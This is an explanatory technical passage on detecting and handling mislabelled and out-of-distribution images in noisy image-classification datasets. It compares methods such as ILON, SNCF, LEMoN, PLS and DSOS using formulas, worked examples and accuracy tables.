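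## Can noisy samples be found by comparing images with one another?

A zoo map in the "wolf" folder looks unlike most of the other pictures there, whatever class the network predicts for it. Some detectors therefore compare images by their features, the vectors a network uses to represent them. A correctly labelled wolf should lie close to many other images labelled "wolf", a dog labelled "wolf" should lie close to images labelled "dog", and the map should lie far from all of these images. How well this works depends on where the features come from and on whether the out-of-distribution images are scattered.

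### Outliers within a class

ILON, the 2018 method of Wang and colleagues, looks for outliers among the images that share a label. It takes the features just before the softmax layer and computes the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around an image with the density around its neighbours. For an image x and its k nearest neighbours o,

reach(x, o) = the larger of d(x, o) and the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour

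density(x) = 1 / (average of reach(x, o) over the neighbours)

LOF(x) = average of density(o) / density(x)

Suppose the average reach is 2 for a typical wolf and 6 for the zoo map. Their densities are then 1/2 = 0.5 and 1/6 ≈ 0.17. The wolf's neighbours have about the same density as the wolf, so its LOF is about 1. The map's nearest neighbours are mostly wolves, which have about three times its density, so its LOF is about 3.

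ILON computes these scores after two epochs of training and again every ten epochs. Each time, it adds up each image's scores so far, rescales the total to a probability of being an outlier, and treats images above 0.5 as suspected outliers. These images stay in training, but their cross-entropy loss is multiplied by one minus that probability.

A second loss changes the features themselves. For two images at distance D it is

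½ D² for a similar pair, and ½ max(0, α − D) for a dissimilar pair

Two images count as similar if they share a label and neither is a suspect. They count as dissimilar if their labels differ or if exactly one of them is a suspect. The loss pulls the clean wolves together and pushes the zoo map at least α away from them, which makes the map easier to find in the next round. The loss excludes pairs of suspects, since two foreign images may or may not have anything in common.

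These are the accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 with 40% OOD noise. The rivals are four methods designed for ID noise.

| Source of the foreign images | Plain training | Best rival | ILON |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 62.9 | 64.6 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet32 | 58.6 | 67.5 | 79.4 |
| Street numbers | 56.4 | 56.9 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR-10 images covered in random noise | 62.0 | 72.7 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-10 images with 75% blacked or whited out | 57.4 | 64.3 | 74.5 |
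| CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 4×4 pixels | 56.9 | 63.6 | 77.3 |

The same network reached 84.9% on clean CIFAR-10, so ILON recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy in the first row. However, Wang and colleagues used a seven-layer network and no data augmentation. A larger network with plain training later reached 88.5% on a similar mix of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the gains in the table are probably larger than a modern setup would give.

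With CIFAR-100 images as the noise, detecting outliers only once instead of repeatedly lowered ILON's accuracy from 79.3% to 70.3%. Removing the second loss and deleting the suspected outliers lowered it from 79.3% to 68.4%. Deleting them but keeping the second loss gave 76.0%, presumably because the suspected outliers then included fewer clean images. The extra computation takes about 2% of the training time.

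ILON doesn't distinguish mislabelled images from out-of-distribution ones. A dog labelled "wolf" is also an outlier in the "wolf" folder, and the method never checks whether it would fit among the dogs. It can therefore limit the harm from such images but can't correct their labels. A deeper problem is that the network producing the features is training on the wrong labels. As it memorises the label "wolf" for the zoo map, the map's features move towards those of the wolves, and only the second loss works against this.

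### Features learned without labels

Albert and colleagues avoided the problem in 2022 by learning the features without any labels. Their method, SNCF (spectral noise clustering from contrastive features), first trains a network by contrastive learning on the whole contaminated set. It makes two altered copies of each image in a batch of B images, with features u′ and u″, and minimises

ℓ = −(1/B) Σ_i log [ exp(s(u″_i, u′_i)/0.2) / Σ_k exp(s(u″_k, u′_i)/0.2) ]

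where s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for features that point the same way and 0 for features at right angles. The loss is low when the network can pick out an image's second copy from all the others in the batch. The word "wolf" plays no part in it, so there is no wrong label to memorise.

Training lasts 2,000 epochs. The detector then sorts the images in four steps:

1. Link each image to its 50 most similar neighbours, with a strength of s³. Cubing makes weak links matter less: a similarity of 0.9 gives a strength of 0.73, but a similarity of 0.5 gives only 0.13.
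2. Put the strengths in a matrix S, with their row totals on the diagonal of D, and compute L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2). Leaving out the very first, take the 20 eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. They give each image 20 new coordinates, and images joined by many strong links end up with similar ones. This is the spectral embedding.
3. Within each class, run OPTICS, a clustering algorithm that arranges the images in a chain of neighbours and records how far it has to reach for each one. Stretches of short reaches are clusters, and images that need a long reach are outliers.
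4. Label the denser cluster clean and the sparser one foreign. Treat the outliers as mislabelled.

Step 1 links each image to a fixed number of neighbours, which allows foreign images to form a cluster. They lie far apart, so a distance limit would leave many of them with no links. With 50 links each, mostly to other foreign images, they stay connected. These links distort the distances between images, so step 4 uses the original features to measure density.

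Albert and colleagues trained a classifier on a version of CIFAR-100 with 40% out-of-distribution and 20% mislabelled images. They relabelled the images judged mislabelled and removed those judged out-of-distribution. The classifier reached 61.8% accuracy when OPTICS ran on the embedding and 54.8% when it ran on the original features. Mixup with no detection reached 59.5%, so detection without the embedding lowered accuracy.

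Treating outliers as mislabelled makes sense when errors are uniform. In the CIFAR-100 example with r_in = r_out = 0.2, the "wolf" folder holds about one mislabelled image from each of the other 99 classes, so a trout has no other trout near it. But if a seller or search engine had put 100 foxes there, they would form a cluster, and step 4 would classify them as clean or foreign. All the ID noise that Albert and colleagues inserted was uniform. For CNWL, where they expected hardly any ID noise, they skipped OPTICS and split the embedded images into two groups with a Gaussian mixture.

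Sorting the images takes fairly little computation. On a desktop processor, the embedding and three runs of OPTICS took 93 seconds for 50,000 images and 79 minutes for a million, and they run only once. The 2,000 epochs of contrastive training must take far more, since the classifier trains for only 100.

Features that are good for comparing images can make other detectors worse. When Albert and colleagues started DSOS from the contrastive network instead of random weights, its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 66.8%. They suggest that a network which already has features for the foreign images memorises their labels more easily. It would then no longer make the unconfident predictions that DSOS uses to detect these images. They had not retuned the method's settings, which may account for some of the drop.

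### Why would foreign images end up on one side?

Contrastive learning tends to produce features with two properties, alignment and uniformity. Alignment means that similar images get similar features. For example, the features of wolf photographs form one or more compact groups, because each photograph resembles altered copies of the others. Uniformity means that the features spread out over the surface of a sphere, because the loss pushes different images apart. The space is a sphere because only the direction of a feature vector matters.

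Albert and colleagues reason that out-of-distribution images are far more varied than images from the known classes, so they should stay spread out on one side of the sphere while the known classes cluster on the other. A flat boundary should then separate the two.

To test this, they trained a linear classifier on the features, using each image's true ID or OOD status as the label. It classified 98.2% of the images correctly in CIFAR-100 with ImageNet32 noise, and 99.7% and 99.5% at two noise levels of CNWL. With the less varied images of Places365 instead of ImageNet32, its error rate more than doubled, from 1.8% to 4.0%.

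These scores are much better than chance. At r_out = 0.2, calling every image in-distribution would be right 80% of the time. The number of dimensions alone doesn't explain the scores either, because a flat boundary in 128 dimensions can usually fit an arbitrary split of only up to about 256 points, and here it split 50,000.

However, good separation doesn't prove the explanation. A uniform spread would put foreign images all over the sphere, including between wolves and trout, and nothing in the loss obviously pushes them to one side. Albert and colleagues treated the separation as an empirical finding and later called for more theoretical work on it. The test also shows only that the features contain the information needed to separate the images, whereas SNCF has to find the groups without being given the true status of any image.

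### Web noise and earlier layers

In 2024 Albert and colleagues repeated the test with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, and a stricter procedure. They trained the classifier on the true status of 45,000 images and tested it on the other 5,000. On CIFAR-100 with ImageNet32 noise, the final features separated the two groups well. On CNWL the final features separated them less well, but features from earlier layers worked better.

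According to the paper, this happens because a search engine returns foreign images that are somewhat related to the query, so they weakly resemble the class. Early layers respond to general properties such as texture, which images of one class share. Only the deeper layers fit the foreign images closely enough to blur the boundary.

This conflicts with the 2022 result, where CNWL gave the best separation. The two papers used different contrastive methods and measures, and the 2022 paper doesn't describe holding any images back. Any of these could explain the conflict.

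Differences between image sources could also explain much of the separation more simply, but neither paper tests this. In CNWL, the clean images come from ImageNet and the wrong ones from a much later Google search. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the foreign images come from another dataset that someone else shrank to 32×32 pixels. A network could tell the groups apart by sharpness, compression or photographic style, regardless of what the pictures show. Such cues should be strongest in early layers. These cues would be missing from an ordinary folder of search results, where the clean and foreign images come from the same source. Testing this explanation would take a dataset in which people had sorted the clean and foreign images from a single search.

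In practice, a detector has to find the boundary between clean and noisy images without knowing which are which. The 2024 method takes the output of an existing detector, mistakes included, and trains a logistic regression to predict it from the contrastive features. Albert and colleagues tried this with PLS, which uses the small-loss rule, and with RRL, which looks for images whose neighbours have other labels. The regression uses features from the second of the network's four blocks. It has only about 128 weights, one per feature, so it can't memorise the detector's output for each of 50,000 images. If the detector's mistakes are scattered, they largely cancel out, for the same reason that scattered wrong labels do early in training.

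The regression caught more of the noise than the detector whose verdicts it was trained on and had a higher AUROC, but classifiers trained on the images it kept were less accurate. Training the regression only on the most confident verdicts made it worse. Training it on just 100 hand-checked images, without the first detector, still gave good detection, especially when noise was heavy.

The regression's scores also differed from its teacher's. During training, the scores of PLS and RRL correlated above 0.8 with each other, but the regression's scores correlated below 0.5 with either. The regression tended to recover clean images with cluttered backgrounds or a small object, which the small-loss rule had rejected as too hard.

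Albert and colleagues report that the separation doesn't extend to foreign images left out of the contrastive training. The 5,000 test images had been included in that training, and only their status was hidden from the regression. The boundary can therefore be used to clean a training set, but not to flag unfamiliar objects once the classifier is in use. Anyone adding new images would have to include them in the contrastive training before sorting them.

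### When foreign images resemble one another

The argument from alignment and uniformity holds only if the foreign images are a random sample of everything, which those in search results are not. Suppose that of 1,000 images labelled "crane", 600 show the bird, 250 show construction cranes and 150 show unrelated things. The construction cranes look alike, so contrastive learning should group them compactly, just as it does with a real class.

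SNCF would then find two clusters, birds and machines, and treat the sparser one as foreign. Birds appear in flight, in water and in close-up, so their cluster might well be the sparser one, and SNCF would then discard the birds and keep the machines. In the 2022 paper, Albert and colleagues suggest, but do not test, having a person look at a few random images from each cluster and decide which clusters are clean, which would solve the crane problem in seconds.

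ILON should work better here, because it sets k to half the number of images with the label. Each machine would need 500 neighbours, but there are only 249 other machines, so its neighbourhood has to include birds. This gives it a low density and a high LOF. With 600 machines and 250 birds, ILON would flag the birds instead.

Real foreign images do form groups. Albert and colleagues clustered the images that SNCF had classified as foreign in WebVision and found groups of faces, hands, human bodies and text, and others that shared only a black or white background. In 2024 they acknowledged that the linear separation might fail for foreign images that look alike. Their regression missed some clean images, mostly ones that showed the right object on a plain background, apparently because the network had grouped these with foreign objects on plain backgrounds. The weaker result with Places365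 is also consistent with such a failure. Neither paper tests this directly by inserting one narrow kind of foreign image, such as construction cranes.

Methods that check only a few neighbours are more vulnerable to this problem. SelfClean, from *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (2023), also learns its features without labels, but it scores foreign and mislabelled images separately. It finds foreign images with single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly joins the two groups whose closest members are nearest, so an isolated image joins late. It finds label errors by dividing an image's distance to the nearest image with the same label by its distance to the nearest image with a different label. A lone dog in the "wolf" folder gets a high ratio, which suggests a wrong label, but two similar dogs in that folder may both get low ratios because each is the other's nearest "wolf".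 SelfClean also looks for near duplicates, and removing them first would prevent the worst cases.

Human labelling errors cause the same problem. Lim and colleagues found clusters of mislabelled deer in CIFAR-10N, and they point out that a mislabelled image's ten nearest neighbours may all share its wrong label. The neighbour rule in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* could then accept the whole cluster as clean.

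Lim and colleagues suggest using a larger neighbourhood. Their method replaces each label with a mixture of the given label, weighted at 0.3, and the labels of the 100 nearest neighbours. If the ten images nearest to a deer are all labelled "dog" but 60 of the nearest 100 are labelled "deer", the correct class still gets a substantial share. The gain was small, about one percentage point when 35% of the labels were wrong and the errors were clustered. A larger neighbourhood also works less well for rare kinds of clean image, because their 100 nearest neighbours may include many images of other kinds.

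### Inventing outliers

Instead of looking for outliers in the data, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GAMR*, create artificial ones. They argue that noisy labels leave the features in a muddle where hard clean images and mislabelled ones overlap, so no selection rule can work well until the features improve. Their method adds these steps to training with two networks, in the manner of DivideMix:

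1. Collect the images that the small-loss rule has judged clean for several epochs in a row.
2. Find the lowest and highest value of each feature over these images. Together the ranges define a box in feature space.
3. Draw random points from the box, and keep those further than a set distance from the average features of every class.
4. Train the network to give real clean images low energy and the random points high energy.

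The energy E is again −log Σ exp(z_c). The added loss is the average of −log(1 − σ(E)) over clean images plus the average of −log σ(E) over the artificial points, where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. This loss pushes the network towards compact classes with empty space between them.

On CIFAR-10 with 80% of the labels changed uniformly, GAMR reached 95.9% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for DivideMix. It also led at 49% class-dependent noise, with 87.9% against 83.7%, though two older methods did slightly better at 40%. The artificial points account for only part of GAMR's lead, since leaving them out lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points.

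How the artificial outliers are chosen matters more than whether they are used. With 20% uniform noise, accuracy was 97.2% with outliers drawn from the box but 82.7% with outliers drawn from Gaussian curves, far below the accuracy with none. Artificial outliers apparently do serious harm when they fall among the real images.

Step 3 may do very little, though. Suppose there are 512 features, a common number for this kind of network, and each has a range of length 1. A random point in the box is then about √(512/12) = 6.5 from the middle. The distance limit was 2.5, so almost every point would pass. This depends on the scale of the features, but it would explain why changing the limit hardly affected accuracy.

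Peng and colleagues put only mislabelled images in their training sets. They used foreign images only in a separate test of the finished classifier, where GAMR's AUROC for unfamiliar images was about three points higher than that of two competing methods. How GAMR would handle foreign images in training is therefore unknown, but step 2 may be vulnerable to them. A coyote labelled "wolf" may pass the small-loss rule, and the network would then learn to give coyotes low energy. The box depends only on the most extreme values, so one foreign image among those judged clean could also stretch it.

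### Features from models trained elsewhere

All the features so far were learned from the contaminated dataset. An alternative is to take them from a model trained on a much larger dataset, usually CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP gives similar features to an image and a text that belong together, so it can also measure how close a picture is to the word "wolf".

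*CLIPCleaner* (2024) uses CLIP to estimate how probable each label is and selects clean images on that basis. A network that selects its own training images tends to reinforce its own mistakes, which is why DivideMix trains two networks. *CLIPCleaner*'s main argument is that CLIP avoids this problem because it hasn't trained on the noisy labels.

LEMoN, the method of Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2024), in *LEMoN*, combines this comparison with neighbours. For an image x with label y the score is

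score = d(x, y) + β s_n + γ s_m

The first term is the distance between the image x and the text of its label y. The second averages how often the labels of the 30 most similar images differ from y. The third averages the distance from x to the images whose labels are nearest to y. Both averages give less weight to distant neighbours and to neighbours whose own image and text don't match, since the mismatched ones may be mislabelled too.

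The table gives the AUROC in percent for finding wrong labels. Of the methods in it, only AUM, the margin averaged over training, needs a classifier trained on the noisy data.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, 40% human errors | CIFAR-100N, 40% human errors | CNWL mini-ImageNet | CNWL Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUM | 98.3 | 92.3 | 83.1 | 70.4 |
| Labels of neighbouring images only | 97.8 | 87.4 | 83.2 | 71.5 |
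| Distance from image to label text only | 92.2 | 80.8 | 89.3 | 69.8 |
| LEMoN, fixed settings | 97.7 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 72.6 |
| LEMoN, settings tuned on checked images | 98.1 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 73.1 |

Comparing images with one another works very well on the CIFAR sets, where every error is ID noise, because a dog labelled "cat" has plenty of correctly labelled dogs among its neighbours. On mini-ImageNet, where most errors are foreign images, comparing each image with its label text works better by six points, and adding the comparison with neighbours barely helps. This is probably because similar foreign images often come from the same search and so share a wrong label.

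Text can also be ambiguous in such cases. The word "crane" fits both the machine and the bird, so CLIP could accept every machine as correctly labelled unless the label were written as something like "crane, a wading bird". No method does well on Stanford Cars, where both the text and the image features would have to distinguish one model year from the next.

LEMoN gives one score for all errors, so it doesn't distinguish mislabelled images from foreign ones. In principle CLIP could help with that too, because a mislabelled dog should match the word "dog" and a zoo map should match no class on the list. Many detectors for unfamiliar test images use such comparisons. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) warns that their results may overstate how well they work. CLIP's training data probably included the supposedly unknown classes, so the detectors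 may be recognising those objects rather than detecting that they are unfamiliar. CLIP's training pairs also came from the web and contain mismatched captions, which can distort its features.

CLIP's prior exposure to similar images matters less when the goal is to clean a dataset, but its features may work poorly on images that are rare on the web. Zhang and colleagues tested LEMoN on chest X-rays paired with radiology reports, after swapping 40% of the reports with others for the same disease. With features from BiomedCLIP, a version trained on biomedical images and text, the AUROC was 66.3% at the fixed settings. Training a CLIP model from scratch on the noisy X-ray data alone raised it to 77.0%, so a large contaminated dataset gave better features than a model trained on apparently cleaner data from a slightly different field. A model trained on the correct reports reached 88.4%, but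 someone cleaning a real dataset wouldn't have those reports.

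## What should be done with each kind of sample once it is found?

Most methods keep mislabelled images and use the network to predict the right class. Out-of-distribution images belong to none of the classes, so a method can leave them out, train the network to make low-confidence predictions on them, or use them in a loss that doesn't involve classes.

### Correcting mislabelled images

SNCF makes pseudo-labels much as DivideMix does, by averaging the predictions for two altered copies of the image and sharpening the result. Jo-SRC takes its pseudo-labels from a mean teacher, a copy of the network whose weights change slowly. After each training step, the teacher's weights are updated to a weighted average of 99% their old values and 1% the network's, so one bad step hardly affects its predictions.

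The risk is confirmation bias, in which the network trains on its own mistakes and grows more confident in them. Suppose a photo of a wolf in snow is labelled "trout", and the network predicts 60% fox and 40% wolf. Sharpening turns this prediction into a pseudo-label of 69% fox and 31% wolf. The loss gradient is −0.09 for the fox score and 0.09 for the wolf score, so the next step raises the fox score. The next pseudo-label gives fox a higher probability still, and over many epochs the prediction can approach 100% fox. The same process would have corrected the label if the network had started at 60% wolf.

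Averaging the network's guesses over copies of an image or over time removes random errors, but not an error that the network makes every time. Jo-SNC, the method in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, therefore uses partial label learning, which gives an image a set of candidate labels instead of one. The image of the snowy wolf could then have both "fox" and "wolf" as candidates.

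### Testing each correction

Albert, Arazo and colleagues (2022), in *Is your noise correction noisy?*, added a test of whether each guess deserves trust. Their method, PLS (pseudo-loss selection), finds noisy images with the small-loss rule. It normally keeps a label only if the mixture model gives it at least a 95% probability of being clean. PLS doesn't try to separate mislabelled images from foreign ones. It gives every noisy image a pseudo-label ŷ from two altered copies, then computes the pseudo-loss

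ℓ_pseudo = −Σ_c ŷ_c log p_c

where p is the prediction for the unaltered image. If the network predicts 90% wolf for all three versions of a mislabelled wolf, the pseudo-loss is about 0.1. If it spreads its prediction for an accordion evenly over 20 classes, the pseudo-loss is 3.0 when the pseudo-label adds up to 1. It is higher still with the scaling in PLS, which sets the largest value to 1.

A second two-part mixture model converts the pseudo-losses into weights. Each image's weight w is the probability that its guessed label is correct, and w multiplies the image's term in the classification loss. Most foreign images should get a low weight, because the network makes no clear prediction for them.

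PLS also trains with a contrastive loss that pulls images of the same class together. When w is close to 1, this loss pulls a corrected wolf towards the other wolves. When w is close to 0, it only pulls the image towards an altered copy of itself, and values in between mix the two. This way, the accordion can still help the network learn general features.

The table shows the best accuracies, in percent, as Albert and colleagues add the parts of PLS. The out-of-distribution images in the middle column come from ImageNet32.

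| Version | CIFAR-100, r_in = 0.4 | CIFAR-100, r_in = 0.2 and r_out = 0.4 | CNWL mini-ImageNet, 40% web noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.3 | 59.5 | 46.4 |
| Pseudo-labels, all trusted | 74.5 | 69.2 | 55.1 |
| Pseudo-labels weighted by w | 75.6 | 69.5 | 55.7 |
| All trusted, with contrastive loss | 76.2 | 70.1 | 58.6 |
| Full PLS | 77.4 | 72.2 | 59.9 |
| Full PLS, but w left out of the contrastive loss | 77.8 | 69.1 | 57.8 |

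Correction seems to add 8 to 10 points, but the first row makes the gain look larger than it is. Its figures in the last two columns are identical to mixup results from earlier papers, and the CIFAR-100 figure comes from 100 epochs of training instead of 200. The borrowed web-noise results are also low. At 20% web noise, the PLS paper lists 47.4% for plain training, but Albert and colleagues got 56.9% when they ran it themselves in 2024.

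The second test adds 0.4 to 1.0 points without the contrastive loss and 1.2 to 2.1 with it. The test matters most in the contrastive loss when there are out-of-distribution images. Leaving w out of that loss lowers the result by 3.1 points in the middle column but slightly improves it when all the noise is ID. A wrong guess apparently does more harm when it pulls an out-of-distribution image, such as an accordion, towards the bridges than when it pulls an ID image, such as a wolf, towards the foxes.

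Confidence or entropy identifies correct guesses about as well as the pseudo-loss does. The advantage Albert and colleagues report over a fixed threshold comes from the mixture, which adjusts the cut-off as the network grows more confident. With r_in = 0.4, the adaptive version reached 78.5% and the best fixed threshold on confidence reached 77.4%. However, the table above gives 77.4% for full PLS at the same noise level, so two reported results for the same method differ by as much as the gain.

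The test misses mistakes that the network makes consistently. If the network classifies every version of the snowy wolf as a fox with 95% confidence, the pseudo-loss is 0.05 and the wrong guess gets nearly full weight. Albert and colleagues found that wrong guesses become harder to identify late in training, as the network becomes confident in all its predictions.

On CIFAR-100 with only uniform ID noise, PLS reached 80.0% accuracy at 20% noise and 63.3% at 80%, two to three points above DivideMix. With no noise, it scored 78.9%, slightly below mixup's 79.3%. On CNWL at 32×32 pixels, it reached 63.1% with 20% web noise and 46.5% with 80%. In the 2024 tests, plain training on only the correctly labelled images gave 60.2% and 46.2% respectively. PLS can do better than this perfect deletion because it also changes how the network trains.

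PLS did especially well on aircraft pictures from the web, reaching 87.6% accuracy compared with 82.5% for DivideMix and 60.8% for plain training. On web pictures of birds and cars, it beat the best competing method by 1.8 and 1.3 points. The comparison excludes methods that use label smoothing, because smoothing alone greatly improves accuracy on these datasets.

### Leaving foreign images out

EvidentialMix leaves out the images it judges out-of-distribution, but only for one epoch. It gives its sorting network new labels for every image, including those left out, so a correctly labelled wolf image rejected in one epoch can return in the next.

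In the tests by Sachdeva and colleagues, EvidentialMix had the best accuracy in 17 of 20 noise settings. DivideMix had the best accuracy in the other three, all at 60% noise. In two of these, all the noise was ID, so there were no foreign images to leave out. In the third, all the noise was foreign images from ImageNet32, and DivideMix was more accurate by 1.3 points even though every pseudo-label it gave them was wrong. When the foreign images came from CIFAR-100, EvidentialMix, which leaves them out, was more accurate by 1.6 points. EvidentialMix's sorting network may have rejected too many clean images in the ImageNet32 test, but Sachdeva and colleagues don't report how many it rejected.

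### Smoothing the label by a fixed amount

Jo-SRC keeps foreign images in training and gives them an almost uniform label. With q_c as the teacher's probability for class c, the new label is

ỹ_c = exp(q_c/10) / Σ_k exp(q_k/10)

Even if the teacher gives one of 100 classes a probability of 100%, that class gets only 1.1% of the label and each of the others gets 1.0%. Training then pushes the network towards an unconfident prediction, so it doesn't memorise the original label. But these labels do a lot of harm when the sorting is wrong. If the method sorts a mislabelled image of a deer as foreign and the network correctly predicts deer with 99% probability, the gradient on the deer score is about 0.98, which strongly pushes the network away from the right answer.

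Yao and colleagues measured the effect of each group of images on CIFAR80N-O, with r_in = 0.16 and r_out = 0.2:

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, with their given labels | 29.4% |
| Images judged clean | 57.1% |
| Plus relabelled ID noise | 61.3% |
| Plus smoothed foreign images | 63.1% |
| Plus the loss that compares two views | 65.8% |

Smoothing the labels of the foreign images is 1.8 points better than leaving those images out, and the spread between repeated runs is about 0.2 points. But only about 60% of the images that Jo-SRC judges foreign in this setting are foreign. Some of the gain may come from smoothing the labels of other images, since Jo-SRC smooths even its clean labels heavily, leaving 40% of each label's weight on the given class.

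In Jo-SNC, the same group switched to negative learning, which trains the network on statements such as "this is not a trout". This suits foreign images well because they belong to none of the listed classes, so every such statement about them is true.

### Softening in proportion to suspicion

DSOS changes the label gradually instead of treating all suspected foreign images alike. Let v be the probability that an image is not foreign, and y its label after any correction of ID noise. The softened label is

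ỹ_c = exp(v y_c/α) / Σ_k exp(v y_k/α), with α = 0.05

Albert and colleagues define v in two contradictory ways. They first state that v = 0 means a foreign image, which fits the formula. They later define v as the probability that an image belongs to the mixture's high-entropy part, which is the foreign part. Under the later definition, foreign images would keep their labels and the others would lose theirs.

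With 100 classes and all of y on one class, that class keeps a share of e^(20v) / (e^(20v) + 99):

| v | Share of the target on the label | Share on each other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.9% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | over 99% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | almost exactly 100% | almost 0% |

The label's share of the target rises steeply with v, from 10% at v = 0.12 to 90% at v = 0.34, and reaches half at v = log(99)/20, or 0.23. An image that is as likely to be foreign as not therefore keeps almost its whole label. The halfway point depends on the number of classes and falls to 0.11 for ten classes. At α = 0.05, the labels of clean images are smoothed far too little to matter, although Albert and colleagues describe the smoothing as moderate.

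They added the parts of DSOS one at a time on CIFAR-100 with r_in = r_out = 0.2:

| Version | Best accuracy | Last accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 63.7% | 55.5% |
| Plus mixup | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| Plus a penalty on uncertain predictions | 67.3% | 63.0% |
| Plus retuning the normalisation layers on unmixed images | 67.6% | 65.7% |
| Plus correction of ID noise | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Plus softening of foreign labels | 70.5% | 70.5% |

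Correcting ID noise adds 0.5 points to best accuracy and 2.1 to last accuracy, so it mainly prevents late memorisation. Softening adds 2.4 and 2.8 points respectively. The two seem to depend on each other at r_out = 0.6 and r_in = 0.2, where last accuracy was 42.9% with correction alone, 40.2% with softening alone and 49.1% with both. The baseline keeps the foreign images under their wrong labels, so these results can't show whether softening is better than deletion.

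Results on real datasets are consistent with the kind of noise each method targets. After training on mini-WebVision, two DSOS networks together reached 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, compared with 75.2% for DivideMix. On Clothing1M, where most errors are probably ID noise, DivideMix reached 74.8% and DSOS 74.1%. Training on mini-WebVision took 19 hours for one DSOS network and 83 hours for DivideMix.

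### Learning from foreign images without a class

SNCF uses foreign images only to improve the features. After sorting the training set, it runs its clustering again on the foreign images, to find groups such as faces or hands. It then trains a new network with two losses:

- A cross-entropy loss on the clean images and the corrected ID noise. Foreign images play no part in it.
- A contrastive loss on all the images. It pulls together images of the same class and foreign images from the same group, and pushes all other pairs apart. A foreign image outside any group has only its own altered copy as a partner.

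A photograph of a hand can help the network learn edges, textures and shapes without directly affecting any class's score. The network first trains for 15 epochs on the images judged clean, so that its predictions are reasonable when correction begins.

Albert and colleagues tested the parts on CIFAR-100 with r_out = 0.4 and r_in = 0.2:

| Version | Best accuracy | Last accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup only | 59.5% | 53.2% |
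| Contrastive loss, no detection | 62.8% | 56.3% |
| ID noise corrected, foreign images removed, no contrastive loss | 61.8% | 61.5% |
| The same, with contrastive loss | 64.5% | 64.0% |
| ID noise corrected, foreign images in the contrastive loss | 65.2% | 64.4% |
| Plus equal sampling of the three kinds | 67.6% | 67.1% |

Using the foreign images instead of removing them adds only 0.7 points. The contrastive loss adds 2.7 points even when the foreign images are removed, so most of its benefit comes from images of the listed classes.

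Equal sampling, in which each batch contains the same number of clean, mislabelled and foreign images, adds another 2.4 points. The classification loss uses two altered copies of each clean image and one of each mislabelled image, so foreign images no longer take up space in its batches. With perfect sorting, the ratio of clean to mislabelled copies would be two to one, which is also the ratio of clean to mislabelled images in this dataset. The gain may therefore come from larger batches of useful images rather than from a better balance, but no test separates the two effects.

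On real web errors at 299×299 pixels, SNCF's best accuracy is barely higher than that of DSOS (55.5% compared with 55.3% at 80% noise in CNWL). But SNCF loses less accuracy by the end of training and finishes 2.7 points ahead.

The next table compares whole methods on CIFAR-100 at r_out = 0.4 and r_in = 0.2, with foreign images from ImageNet32:

| Method | Treatment of foreign images | Best accuracy |
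|---|---|---|
| Jo-SRC | Almost uniform label | 61.7% |
| EvidentialMix | Left out for the epoch | 61.9% |
| DSOS | Label softened by suspicion | 62.5% |
| SNCF | Contrastive loss only | 67.6% |
| PLS | Pseudo-label, with a low weight if doubtful | 72.2% |

PLS scored highest although it doesn't separate mislabelled images from out-of-distribution ones. It trained for twice as many epochs as SNCF, so its lead doesn't prove that separation is unnecessary. But its simplest version, which treats every pseudo-label as reliable and has no contrastive loss, also scored higher than SNCF. Estimating how reliable a pseudo-label is may be as useful as detecting whether an image is out-of-distribution.

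### Modelling the noise instead of sorting it

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Extended T*, avoid sorting altogether. They build on the label-transition matrix T, whose entry T_ij is the probability that an image of class i carries the label j. If a network knows T, it can learn the true classes from noisy labels, because

P(label j | x) = Σ_i T_ij P(class i | x)

The usual matrix has one row and one column per class, and so no place for a zoo map. Xia and colleagues add a row for a single "meta class" that contains everything foreign. For the wolf-and-dog project, the matrix might be:

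| True class | Labelled "wolf" | Labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Anything else | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The network has an output for the meta class during training but ignores it when classifying test images. Let g be its predicted probabilities for the three true classes. The loss for an image with label j then has the weight

g_j / Σ_i T_ij g_i

Suppose the network predicts 10% wolf, 10% dog and 80% "anything else" for a map labelled "wolf". The denominator is 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.56 = 0.65, so the map gets a weight of 0.1/0.65 = 0.15. A clear wolf with the same label, at 95% wolf, 3% dog and 2% "anything else", gets a weight of 1.2.

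To estimate the matrix, Xia and colleagues look for anchor points, images that almost certainly belong to one class. The label probabilities of a perfect wolf are simply the "wolf" row of the matrix. The method works as follows:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels and take its features.
2. Use k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of several cluster centres, to form one more cluster than there are classes.
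3. Treat the smallest cluster as the meta class, and name each of the others after its most common label.
4. Find an anchor point for each class, using an image near the cluster's centre for the meta class, and read off the network's label probabilities.
5. Adjust the estimated matrix slightly during the final training.

The third step requires foreign images to be rarer than every class. If the clusters matched the true classes and the classes were equally common, r_out would have to be below 1/(C + 1), which is 9% for ten classes and 1% for 100. Only one of the 12 noise mixes that Xia and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 meets this condition, and search results like those in mini-WebVision are far from meeting it. The method also needs foreign images to form one cluster, which is more plausible for images of street numbers than for random web images.

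A single row for the meta class is accurate only if all foreign images receive labels in the same proportions. But in search results, a coyote is much more likely to be labelled "wolf" than a construction machine is. Xia and colleagues therefore also divide the training set into two or three groups of similar images and estimate a matrix for each, which requires anchor points for every class in every group.

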